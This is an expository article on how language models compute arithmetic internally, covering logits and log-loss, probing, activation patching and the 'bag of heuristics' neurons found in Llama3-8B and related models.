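# How language models narrow down candidate answers in arithmetic and reasoning

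## What a language model is trained to predict, and how its workings are studied

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every candidate for what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model that completes "36 + 59 =" with 95 could have reached the answer in at least three ways. It may have memorized the sum from its training text and stored it in its weights. It may have used the column method taught at school: add 6 and 9, write the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1. Or it may have combined several partial clues, such as that the sum is around 90 and that it ends in 5, each too weak to give the answer alone.

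Engineers write the training procedure, but they don't choose which of these three methods the model uses. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that models work out their own strategies during training, and that their developers cannot simply read those strategies off afterwards. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) points out that arithmetic is a good place to find out which method a model learns when it is trained to predict the next piece of text, because a network could in principle solve arithmetic by any of the three.

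A model's explanation of how it did a sum may not match how it computed the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, how it had got 95. It described the column method, including carrying the 1. Their trace of the network's internals instead showed a rough estimate of the sum running alongside a separate computation of the last digit. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but having learned to do sums through a different process.

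### Tokens, logits and log-loss

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens, which may be words, fragments of words, single characters or, in some models, whole numbers. For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 1 to the logit of 95 multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7. Adding 1 to the logits of all numbers that end in 5 raises their odds against all other tokens by the same factor, but doesn't change their odds against each other.

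Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was one half, and about 10 bits if it was one in a thousand.

Suppose the next token is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 99. There are 199 possible answers, from 0 to 198, and a network that spreads its probability evenly over them has a log-loss of 7.6 bits. If the network can work out only the last digit, it can spread its probability over just the sums that end in that digit. Twenty of the possible sums end in 5, so when the answer is 95, the network gives it a probability of one in twenty and the log-loss falls to 4.3 bits. A guess drawn from this distribution would still usually be wrong, since its chance of being right has risen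 only from 0.5% to 5%, but the log-loss has already fallen by 3.3 bits.

This is why partial clues are worth learning. The same incentive applies outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a conversation, and it continued with pickleball. The model had no information about any such person, but the next word was very likely the name of a sport, and the training objective rewards a plausible guess. A network that can add has an even lower loss, close to 0 bits, so the reward for partial clues doesn't by itself mean that a network will learn only those.

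### What has to happen in one forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a running sum. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each one adds its output to it, so that after L layers the vector at a position is

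h(L) = h(0) + Σ [ attention(k) + MLP(k) ], summed over the layers k = 1 to L

where h(0) is the vector for the token itself. This running vector is the residual stream.

The two terms in the brackets do different jobs. Attention moves information between positions. In "36 + 59 =" the answer has to appear after the equals sign, whose own vector starts out with nothing in it about 36 or 59, and attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) copy that information across. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works within a single position and consists of thousands of neurons. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, write its output as

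MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The vector kᵢ, the neuron's key, fixes the input pattern to which neuron i reacts. The function σ turns the strength of the match into an activation, and the neuron then adds its value vector vᵢ to the residual stream in proportion to that activation. (Llama 3, the family of open models from Meta on which much of the arithmetic research relies, has an extra gate in this formula, but each neuron still contributes one activation times one fixed vector.)

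After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are roughly a sum too, so researchers can calculate how much a single neuron directly adds to the logit of 95, 85 or any other candidate. The sum is only approximate because the network rescales the stream before computing the logits. A neuron also affects the logits indirectly, because later layers respond to its output.

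A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces probabilities for the next token. If the model must answer immediately, it has to do the whole addition in that pass. Each layer runs only once, and the model can keep a carried 1 only in the residual stream. Llama 3 represents every whole number from 0 to 999 as one token, so it outputs both digits of 95 together, whereas column addition produces the 5 first and then the 9.

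Gemma, a family of open models from Google, splits numbers into single digits, much as school arithmetic does, but writes the answer from left to right. For 347 + 258 = 605, it must first write the 6, which depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied models with whole-number tokens, warn that the same analysis might give different results for models that split numbers into digits.

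A language model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain of thought. It generates each token in a new forward pass that can read the earlier tokens, so it can write down carries and use them later. Studies of how the network does arithmetic internally usually rule this out by ending the prompt at the equals sign and examining the next token.

### Information present and information used

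Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number computed in a forward pass. The hard part is working out what those numbers represent and which of them the answer depends on.

Researchers use linear probes to study what a model's residual stream represents. A linear probe is a small classifier, trained separately from the model, that predicts some property from the residual stream at one layer and position. Nikankin and colleagues trained such probes on Llama3-8B to pick the correct result out of 1,000 possible answers. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, which suggested that the MLPs in the second half of the network form the answer.

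A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that the probe is separate from the model, whose later layers may not use what the probe picks up. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, provide a clear example. They tested a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on 800 three-digit additions, chosen so that the model got about half of them wrong. In the late layers, several kinds of probe recovered the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time. Even if all their misses fell on sums that the model got wrong, the probes would still have found the correct first digit for roughly four in five of those.

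The probe may have learned to add the inputs itself. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where probes could read the digits of the two input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy but could not yet recover the sum, so access to the inputs was evidently not enough. They think the late layers hold partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe sharpens and the model sometimes fails to turn into the right output. Barez and colleagues recommend also training the same probe on random labels, as a control, to see how much of its accuracy remains.

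The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the network ended there, and lists the tokens that would come out on top. Barez and colleagues report that early layers tend to give diffuse predictions and that later ones narrow them, with exceptions. That sounds like direct evidence of candidates dropping out one by one, but I would be wrong to lean on it without support from elsewhere

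The lens assumes that the middle layers already store information in the format the output step expects, but they may not. It also shares the probe's weakness, since a token it decodes from a layer may play no part in the answer.

To show use, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching they run the model on two prompts and replace one internal value in one run with its counterpart from the other. Nikankin and colleagues took "226 − 68 =", with the answer r = 158, and a second prompt such as "21 + 17 =", with the answer r′ = 38. They swapped in the output of one MLP layer or attention head from the second prompt and compared the probabilities before the swap (p) and after it (q):

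E = ½ [ (q(r′) − p(r′)) / p(r′) + (p(r) − q(r)) / q(r) ]

If a swap halves the probability of 158 and doubles that of 38, E equals 1. A component with a large average E matters to the computation. MLP layers mattered more than attention heads, and only a few of the heads had a noticeable effect.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that putting a value from the intact prompt into the altered run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the opposite swap tests whether it is necessary. In its worked example, about a circuit that responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace", the restoring swap identifies a single neuron, while the disrupting swap also identifies everything that feeds into it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cautions that such results are often overstated. A patch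 that changes the output shows one way to control the behaviour, but other routes through the network may work equally well.

Ablation is a cruder method in which researchers set a component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measure how much worse the model performs. A large drop in performance is good evidence that the component was needed, but a small one is ambiguous because a redundant component may have compensated.

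Ablating everything except a chosen set of components gives a test of a circuit, the subset of the model that supposedly carries out the task. The resulting score is the circuit's faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues define it as

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

where NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, c is the circuit running with the rest averaged out, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component averaged out. Their arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B scored 0.96 on average over the four basic operations.

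That figure is high, but it measures logits, and they use it as a stand-in for accuracy. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, NL is 0.95, yet the model still gives the wrong answer nearly three times the probability of the correct one. They also tested only prompts that the full model answers correctly, so the score doesn't cover additions it gets wrong. Naganna and colleagues use a similar score for sets of neurons, but they leave all attention heads and all layers before the sixteenth intact, so a high score applies only to the late MLPs.

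Lindsey and colleagues instead study features, learned components that each stand for one property, such as "the sum ends in 5". They train a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, with 30 million features, and graph which features affect which others on a given prompt. The graph describes the substitute, so they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the original model. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

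Any single method gives only limited support for a claim about mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a reasonable standard: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should hold on examples not used to find the circuit.

### Recall, heuristics and full solutions

If the sum changes from 36 + 59 to 36 + 58, a network that relies on recall needs a different stored entry. It would need 10,000 entries to cover every ordered pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The column method uses the same steps for both sums, with 8 in place of 9. A rule that favours answers ending in 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 no longer applies, but a rule that favours answers in the nineties when the inputs are near 36 and near 60 still does, and it supports almost the same candidates as before.

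Rules of this last sort are heuristics, which are simple rules that hold for one pattern of inputs and favour the answers that fit. A heuristic can be reliable and still leave many possible answers. For example, two numbers ending in 6 and 9 always have a sum ending in 5, but many numbers end in 5. A full solution is a computation that determines the correct answer on every input of the task. Candidate narrowing is a broader term for any computation that moves probability towards a smaller set of possible answers, whether or not only one remains.

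Heuristics that each do part of a computation can together form a full solution. If one set of rules always gets the last digit of a sum right, and another always places the sum within the correct run of ten consecutive numbers, exactly one candidate fits both on every input. A complete table of stored sums is also a full solution for a limited range. Nikankin and colleagues describe what they found as a "bag of heuristics", many rules that act side by side in no order and whose contributions the network sums. They place it between memorisation and a robust algorithm. Researchers have to measure whether a particular bag leaves one candidate on every input. They can't identify the method from a test score on two-digit sums, because a full table, the column method and a good enough bag would all get 100%.

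## How partial clues add up to one answer

No rule in a bag of heuristics has to pick out the answer by itself. The network adds the rules' contributions to the logits, and softmax turns that sum into a product. Write cₘ(i) for the amount that component m adds to the logit of candidate i. The probability of candidate i is then

pᵢ = exp(Σₘ cₘ(i)) / Σⱼ exp(Σₘ cₘ(j)) = Πₘ exp(cₘ(i)) / Σⱼ Πₘ exp(cₘ(j))

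because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. Each component multiplies every candidate's share by some factor, and the division at the end makes the shares add up to 1. A candidate does well only if its factors are high on the whole, and one factor close to zero is usually enough to sink it.

In *Products of Experts*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (1999) proposed the same rule for combining statistical models. It multiplies the probabilities that several simple models, called experts, give to the same data and rescales the result. In one of his examples, a model of sentences, one expert checks that the tenses agree and another checks that the verb agrees with its subject. Each expert alone accepts a huge number of bad sentences, but both accept far fewer. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, notes that the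 experts' outputs don't have to be probabilities as long as they are positive, and exp(cₘ(i)) always is.

The formula leaves out a normalization step that rescales the residual stream, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) places just before the unembedding matrix. For a given prompt, this amounts to dividing all the contributions by one common number, which makes the final distribution sharper or flatter but doesn't change the order of the candidates. Because of this rescaling, a component with a large output slightly weakens all the others.

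### 47 + 38 in three clues

Take 47 + 38 = 85, and again treat all 199 possible sums as equally likely. Now add three clues that are always right and that rule out every candidate they don't fit:

| Clue | Candidates left | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 199 | 7.64 bits |
| between 80 and 89 | 10 | 3.32 bits |
| odd | 5 (81, 83, 85, 87, 89) | 2.32 bits |
| multiple of 5 | 1 (85) | 0 bits |

Two of these clues are easy to get from the inputs. One number is odd and the other is even, so the sum is odd. 47 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and 38 leaves a remainder of 3, so the sum is a multiple of 5. The range is harder to get, because the tens digits alone only narrow the sum to between 70 and 88.

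The order of the clues doesn't affect the outcome. Used alone, the range clue removes 4.3 bits of uncertainty, "odd" removes 1.0 and "multiple of 5" removes 2.3, which add up to almost exactly the 7.6 bits the network started with. The amounts add because the clues are nearly independent. For example, about half of all the candidates are odd, and so are half of those between 80 and 89. If the second clue had been "above 75", it would have removed nothing after the first.

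Averaging the clues would work much worse. Suppose the network took the mean of three distributions, one spread over the 10 numbers in the range, one over the 99 odd numbers and one over the 40 multiples of 5. The answer 85 would get a probability of only 4.5%. Hinton points out that a mixture, his term for such a weighted average, can't be sharper than the models in it, whereas a product can be if the models put their misplaced probability on different wrong candidates.

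Treating the 199 sums as equally likely is a simplification. If both inputs are random, 100 pairs of numbers add up to 99 and only one pair adds up to 198. A network that has learned these frequencies starts with about 7.4 bits of uncertainty.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found sums of this kind when Pythia-2.8b, an open language model, recalled facts (*Summing Up The Facts*, 2024). Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads raise the logits of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others raise the logits of countries, such as Italy and Spain, largely regardless of the building. Italy gets support from both groups. The first group isn't very selective, and one of its heads promotes "basketball" even when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. The right answer usually ranked first, but the researchers counted the model as correct whenever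 that answer was among the ten highest logits.

### Clues with a finite weight

Real components add finite amounts to logits, so they make candidates less likely without removing them. Suppose that a clue adds w to the logits of k candidates out of N, that the correct answer is one of the k, and that all logits were equal before. The correct answer now has the probability

p = e^w / (k e^w + N − k)

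and the loss, −ln p, is

L(w) = ln(k + (N − k) e^(−w))

This is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). At w = 0 the loss is ln N, as if there were no clue. As w grows, it approaches ln k, the loss for a clue that excludes everything else. Its slope is

dL/dw = −(N − k) e^(−w) / (k + (N − k) e^(−w))

which is minus the probability that still lies outside the favoured class. The slope is steepest at the start, so even a faint version of a clue pays off at once, and the gain shrinks as the class fills up.

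Weak clues can also favor one answer strongly when combined. If each of the three clues for 47 + 38 multiplies the odds of its candidates by 100 (a weight of about 4.6), the range clue alone gives 85 a probability of 8.4%, "multiple of 5" alone gives it 2.4%, and "odd" alone gives it 1.0%. All three together give it 80%. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to the 24 numbers that fit exactly two of the clues, such as 80, 87 and 95, which get 0.8% each.

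### Clues that are sometimes wrong

So far, a larger weight has always been better. That changes if the clue is wrong with probability ε, meaning that the correct answer then lies outside the k favoured candidates. In those cases its logit doesn't get the extra w, so the loss is L(w) + w. The average loss is

(1 − ε) L(w) + ε (L(w) + w) = L(w) + εw

The first term falls as w grows, but ever more slowly, while the second rises in a straight line. The minimum is where the two slopes cancel, which happens when the probability outside the favoured class equals ε:

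(N − k) / (k e^w + N − k) = ε

Solving for the weight gives

e^w = (1 − ε)(N − k) / (εk)

The right-hand side is a ratio of odds. The odds that the answer is in the class are k to N − k before the clue fires and 1 − ε to ε afterward. The best weight is the logarithm of the factor by which the clue multiplies these odds, which is the same weight given by Bayes' rule for updating on evidence. A clue that is right no more often than chance, with 1 − ε = k/N, gets a weight of zero.

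Suppose the clue "between 80 and 89" is wrong one time in ten. Its best factor is 0.9 × 189 / (0.1 × 10) = 170, which is a weight of 5.1. The losses, in bits, are:

| Weight w | Clue always right | Clue wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.64 | 7.64 |
| 1 | 6.31 | 6.46 |
| 3 | 4.28 | 4.71 |
| 5.1 | 3.47 | 4.21 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 4.77 |
| 20 | 3.32 | 6.21 |
| 30 | 3.32 | 7.65 |

At a weight of 30, the network does slightly worse than if it had ignored the clue, even though the clue is right 90% of the time, because the occasional wrong clues now hurt performance more than the correct ones help.

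With the best weight, the network puts exactly 90% of its probability on a class that contains the answer 90% of the time. Forecasters call such predictions calibrated. The network leaves the other 10% on answers outside the class because log-loss is lowest when that share matches how often the clue fails.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove a general version for yes-or-no predictions in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no reworking of its output probabilities would lower its expected loss. For example, if a predictor gives 99% in cases that turn out true 90% of the time, replacing each 99% with 90% lowers the loss. The result holds for log-loss and any other loss whose average is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability.

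But minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee calibration, because the model may be unable to make the correction. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve. In their data, the true probability is 0 on the left, one half in the middle and 1 on the right. An S-curve can't follow those steps, so even the best-fitting one is badly calibrated.

Large networks are more flexible. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that a base model, one trained only to predict text, should have no easy improvements left. If it is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would be an easy improvement. They fully prove only one of the three steps in their argument, but their experiments support the conclusion. On four sets of questions, base models with 0.5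 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that used chain of thought. The formula for w therefore fits a base model that answers immediately better than it fits a finished chatbot. The experiments measured confidence in whole answers, so they don't show whether each clue inside the network has its ideal weight.

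### Overlapping clues

Adding the best weights of several clues is correct only if the clues fail independently. Rennie, Shih and colleagues (2003) describe what happens when they don't in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers*. Naive Bayes is a simple method for sorting documents by topic that adds up one weight per word as if the words were independent. For example, if it has to separate documents about Boston from documents about San Francisco, it counts each mention of San Francisco twice, because "San" and "Francisco" nearly always occur together. A document that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times then gets six units of evidence for San Francisco and five for Boston, so the method picks the wrong city.

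The same can happen with sums. Suppose two components both detect "between 80 and 89" from the same information, so they are both right 90% of the time and both wrong the other 10%. If each uses a weight of 5.1, which would be best for it alone, the odds on that range rise to about 1,530 to 1, or 99.9%, even though the clue is still wrong one time in ten. The average loss rises from 4.2 to 4.8 bits, and when the clue is wrong, the loss is about 18 bits instead of 11.

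*Improved Naive Bayes for Extremely Skewed Misclassification Costs* describes this overconfidence as typical of naive Bayes, whose probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 because the effects of correlated features compound. The method still often picks the right class. Counting the range clue twice doesn't change which candidates that clue favours, so a test that scores only the top answer may miss the overconfidence, while log-loss detects it.

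Naive Bayes counts duplicate clues twice because it sets each word's weight separately. A language model can avoid this because training on log-loss adjusts all of its weights together, so two identical clues can end up with half the weight each. But half the weight is too little on inputs where only one of the two components responds. Getting those inputs right as well takes an additional mechanism, such as a later layer that reacts to the combination of the two. Double counting does no harm when the clues are never wrong, because it only excludes the same candidates again.

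### Parity, where partial clues don't exist

In some tasks, partial clues don't help. One example is finding the parity of a string of random bits, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even, when each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Even with all but one of the bits known, any guess has a 50% chance of being right, because the missing bit decides the answer. The loss stays at 1 bit until the last bit is known, then drops to 0. In the formula for the best weight, N = 2, k = 1 and ε = ½ give e^w = 1, so any such clue has a weight of zero.

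Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, study a harder version in which only some of the bits count and the learner has to find out which. They write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of a set S of positions is the product of the bits in S. For the right set S and a guessed set S′, the average of the product of the two parities is

E[χ_S(x) · χ_S′(x)] = 1 if S′ = S, and 0 otherwise

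Bits in both sets cancel because each is multiplied by itself. The remaining bits are independent and average zero, so their product also averages zero. A guess with two of three positions right therefore scores no better than one with none right. If three of 50 bits count, there are 19,600 possible sets, and only one correlates with the answer. Networks can still learn small cases, but usually after a long period with no visible progress.

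The result depends on each bit being equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each bit were 1 a tenth of the time, a rule that left out one relevant bit would still be right in 90% of cases and should get a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2.

Addition also contains a small parity problem, because whether the sum is odd depends on both inputs jointly, as does its last digit. Suppose a network has information about only one input, 47, and the other could be any whole number below 100. This gives no information about the sum's parity or last digit, but it does place the sum between 47 and 146, which leaves 100 of 199 candidates. A rough estimate of the size can therefore improve gradually as the network processes more information about either number, but the network can't determine whether the sum is odd until it combines the parities of both.

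## Neurons that each make a class of answers more likely

Nikankin and colleagues looked for real clues, like the three hypothetical ones for 47 + 38, among the neurons of four open models: Llama3-8B, the larger Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models no extra training on arithmetic, because they wanted to know what ordinary training on text produces.

Each prompt consisted of a number from 0 to 300, an operator, a second number and an equals sign, with no worked examples before it. The correct answer had to be a single token, and division ignored remainders, so 45 ÷ 4 counted as 11. Llama3-8B got 97% of the additions right, 96% of the subtractions, 84% of the multiplications and 92% of the divisions. Of the older models, Pythia-6.9B got 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions right, and GPT-J got 23% and 9%. Both did better at division, but half of the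 valid division prompts have the answer 0.

The researchers analysed only prompts that a model answered correctly, so their account of subtraction in Pythia is based on the one prompt in 25 that it gets right. Most of the evidence comes from the two Llama models, and the most detailed results are for Llama3-8B.

### From 226 − 68 to 158

In the first layer of Llama3-8B, MLP neurons attach information to each number separately. One neuron fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68, and a third for numbers near 17 or 170.

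Attention heads then copy this information to the equals sign. Three heads do this for all four operations. One in layer 2 copies the operator, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 16 copies the first. When Nikankin and colleagues blocked the number and operator tokens from receiving information from earlier tokens, the circuit worked as well as before, so the heads seem to deliver 226 and 68 separately, before any subtraction. Addition, subtraction and division each need six heads. Multiplication needs 20, and its circuit has the lowest faithfulness, 0.90 compared with an average of 0.96.

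The MLPs from layer 16 onwards, where the probes could decode the answer, do the rest of the computation. The researchers patched the neurons there one at a time and ranked them by their effect E. The top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness when the researchers held all the others at their averages. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each operation. On average, the sets for two operations share 54% of the neurons that appear in either, or about 70% of each set.

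Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is part of the subtraction circuit. The researchers plotted its activation for every pair of inputs and found that it fired strongly when the difference was between 150 and 180. They then applied the logit lens to its value vector and found that the neuron raises the logits of numbers in the same range. For 226 − 68, it therefore raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, along with those of nearby wrong answers.

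Other neurons have to separate 158 from its neighbours. Rules of the types that Nikankin and colleagues describe could do this in three steps. There are 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180. Both inputs are even, so the difference is even, which leaves 16 of them. 226 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 and 68 leaves a remainder of 3, so the difference leaves a remainder of 3, and only 158, 168 and 178 remain. A rule for results with a 5 in the middle then picks out 158. The real neurons only shift logits, so the model answers 158 because that number ends up with the highest logit.

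### The types of rule

Nikankin and colleagues sorted the rules into five types, which they defined by looking at plots of neuron activations:

| Type | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an input or the result lies in an interval | the result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | an input or the result leaves a certain remainder | both inputs leave 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | an input or the result has certain digits in certain places | 1 in the hundreds and 2 in the units |
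| Equal operands | the two inputs are the same | 68 − 68, where the neuron promotes 0 |
| Several results | the result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | the result is 4, 5 or 7 |

A neuron can have several labels. For example, one that fires for results in the 250s fits both a range and a digit pattern.

The neurons also differ in how they use the pattern they detect. A direct heuristic responds to both inputs together and promotes the matching answers. For example, the ten numbers whose logits neuron 9208 in layer 31 raises most in the addition circuit are exactly 250 to 259. An indirect heuristic responds to individual inputs and often promotes numbers that make no sense as answers. Neuron 10226 in layer 16 fires when the inputs are small, yet the numbers it promotes most include 922, 169 and 322. The researchers think that such neurons prepare information for later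 layers. If so, the logit formula for independent clues directly describes only part of the circuit, because indirect heuristics affect the answer through other neurons.

To label thousands of neurons, the researchers wrote an algorithm. For a given rule, let R be the set of prompts that fit it and k the number of prompts in R. Let T be the k prompts on which the neuron responds most strongly. The match is

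score = |R ∩ T| / k

and the neuron gets the label if the score is at least 0.6. For direct heuristics, the algorithm first multiplies the neuron's activation on each prompt by the logit that its value vector gives to the correct answer. A neuron then scores well only if it both fires on the right prompts and promotes the right answers. With this method they could label 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation.

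### What happens without a rule

A label describes when a neuron fires, so the researchers still had to show that the network depends on that neuron. In their first knockout experiment, they took one rule at a time and set every neuron with that label to zero. They then tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the prompts that fit, and by less on the others.

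The model still answered about two thirds of the affected prompts correctly. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. First, some neurons fail to fire on prompts that fit their rule, so removing them makes no difference on those prompts. Second, several kinds of rule apply to each prompt. If every neuron that favours even results were removed, the model could still answer 226 − 68 with 158, because a rule for results that end in 8 also disfavours odd numbers.

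We would expect this robustness from a bag of heuristics, but it is weak evidence against an algorithm. A network could carry out an algorithm's steps in several places at once, and would then still work after losing one copy.

In the second knockout experiment, the researchers worked out which rules each prompt fits and removed the neurons that matched those rules best. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons chosen at random from those associated with rules the prompt doesn't fit. The labels therefore predict which neurons a model needs for a particular sum. The effect appeared in all four models and was clearest in the two Llama models.

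But some of that difference follows from how the algorithm labels neurons. It labels them by the prompts on which they fire, so the neurons with matching labels are mostly the active ones, and setting an inactive neuron to zero changes little whatever its label. For direct heuristics, the score also includes the neuron's support for the correct answer. The experiment shows that many neurons with partial rules jointly produce the answer, but it is weaker evidence that "remainder 2 when divided by 5" is the best description of any one of them.

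### Sums that come out wrong

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B had answered correctly with 50 that it had got wrong, and found that the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average. This suggests that the errors didn't happen because too few rules applied to the prompt, which would be a possible explanation if the answer depends on enough rules firing.

They then added up the heuristic neurons' contributions to the logit of the correct answer, based on how strongly each neuron fired and how much its value vector favours that answer. This total was slightly lower for prompts the model got wrong. They conclude that the model fails mainly because the rules support the right answer too weakly, not because rules are missing.

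The difference was small, and the measure adds up only the support for the correct answer. Neurons can strongly support the correct answer, 158, and the model can still produce 168 if the same neurons support 168 slightly more. To explain a particular error, one would also have to add up the support for the wrong answer the model gave.

### How much the labels can bear

A threshold of 0.6 is strict for some rules and lenient for others. A neuron unrelated to a rule would score about k/N by chance, where N is the total number of prompts. For "the first number is even", chance gives 0.5, so a neuron with only a mild preference for even numbers can pass. For a particular remainder after division by 13, chance gives 0.08, so 0.6 is strict. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold after estimating by hand how many false and missed labels each value would produce, but they used the same threshold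 for every rule. The 91% figure therefore includes both strong matches and some that may be weak.

The labels are also approximate. The algorithm tries only certain intervals, so a neuron that fires when the second number is between 105 and 205 gets the label "100 to 200". Neuron 1647 in layer 29 is labelled "the difference is divisible by 8", but the ten numbers it promotes most, including 192, 384 and 96, are all divisible by 16. The researchers acknowledge that they looked for patterns a person would recognise, and that the network may use others. They inspected some of the 9% of neurons that got no label and saw no clear pattern.

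The heuristic labels describe what a neuron responds to and which answers it promotes, but not how its input is computed. For a neuron to respond to "a difference between 150 and 180", earlier stages of the network must first estimate 226 − 68. It remains unclear whether those stages also use a jumble of rules or something more systematic.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue for more structure. They found largely separate groups of neurons whose activations depend on the units, tens or hundreds digits. In one example, the model computes 347 + 231 = 578, but the units group's activations are replaced with those from a run on 261 + 512 = 773. If that group alone controls the last digit, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, with the cut-off for group membership that worked best, such swaps produced exactly the expected answer for 51% of additions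 when they targeted the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

Baeumel and colleagues also report digit-specific groups in Gemma 2 9B, which splits numbers into single digits. Nikankin and colleagues had warned about models that split numbers this way. The finding makes the difference in tokens seem less decisive, though it doesn't show that the groups consist of the same heuristics.

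Baeumel and colleagues take their results as evidence that models solve arithmetic through a structured process and not merely through heuristics. I think the two accounts are closer than that suggests, because a group of neurons that controls the last digit could consist of many neurons that each favour certain last digits. Such a group would still be more organised than "bag of heuristics" implies. The digit groups are also far from sparse, since about 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them for addition, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The main experiments by Baeumel and colleagues used only sums without carries, where each digit of the answer depends on one column alone, but they report the same mechanisms for sums with carries in a supplementary experiment on Llama 3 8B.

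### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Llama-3-8B's accuracy at multiplication depends on how the problem is written. Naganna and colleagues gave it the same 2,520 multiplications in three formats. It solved 75% of them as symbols, 97% as Python code and 65% as word problems. The gap between symbols and code was wider in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, which solved 21% as symbols and 73% as code.

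One possible explanation is that the model uses different neurons for each format. To test this, Naganna and colleagues ranked the late MLP neurons by importance separately for each format, using only problems that the model solved. The overlap between formats was greatest when they kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it shrank when they added lower-ranked neurons.

The shared neurons were also sufficient for most of the late computation. The researchers kept the shared neurons drawn from the top 100 to 500 per layer and replaced every other late neuron's activation with an average. For addition and subtraction, this brought faithfulness close to that of the full model. Multiplication and division needed larger sets. Removing the shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

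Naganna and colleagues tested whether the shared neurons could correct problems that the model solved in one format but got wrong in another, such as a sum it solved as code but not as symbols. They copied the activations of these neurons at the last token from the successful run into the failed one and changed nothing else. With the rankings cut off at about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. For multiplication, it corrected 80% to 85%. For division, copying from word problems to symbols corrected about 90%, but copying from code was less reliable and got worse with larger sets of neurons. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost nothing.

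Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from wrong activations in a shared circuit rather than from a different circuit. The data fit that conclusion, but copying activations from a successful run into a failed one doesn't show where the failure began. The late neurons already favour the right answer in the successful run, so copying their activations carries over much of that answer. This shows that the network uses these neurons' output in the same way in both formats. The original error may have occurred in the earlier layers that supply their input.

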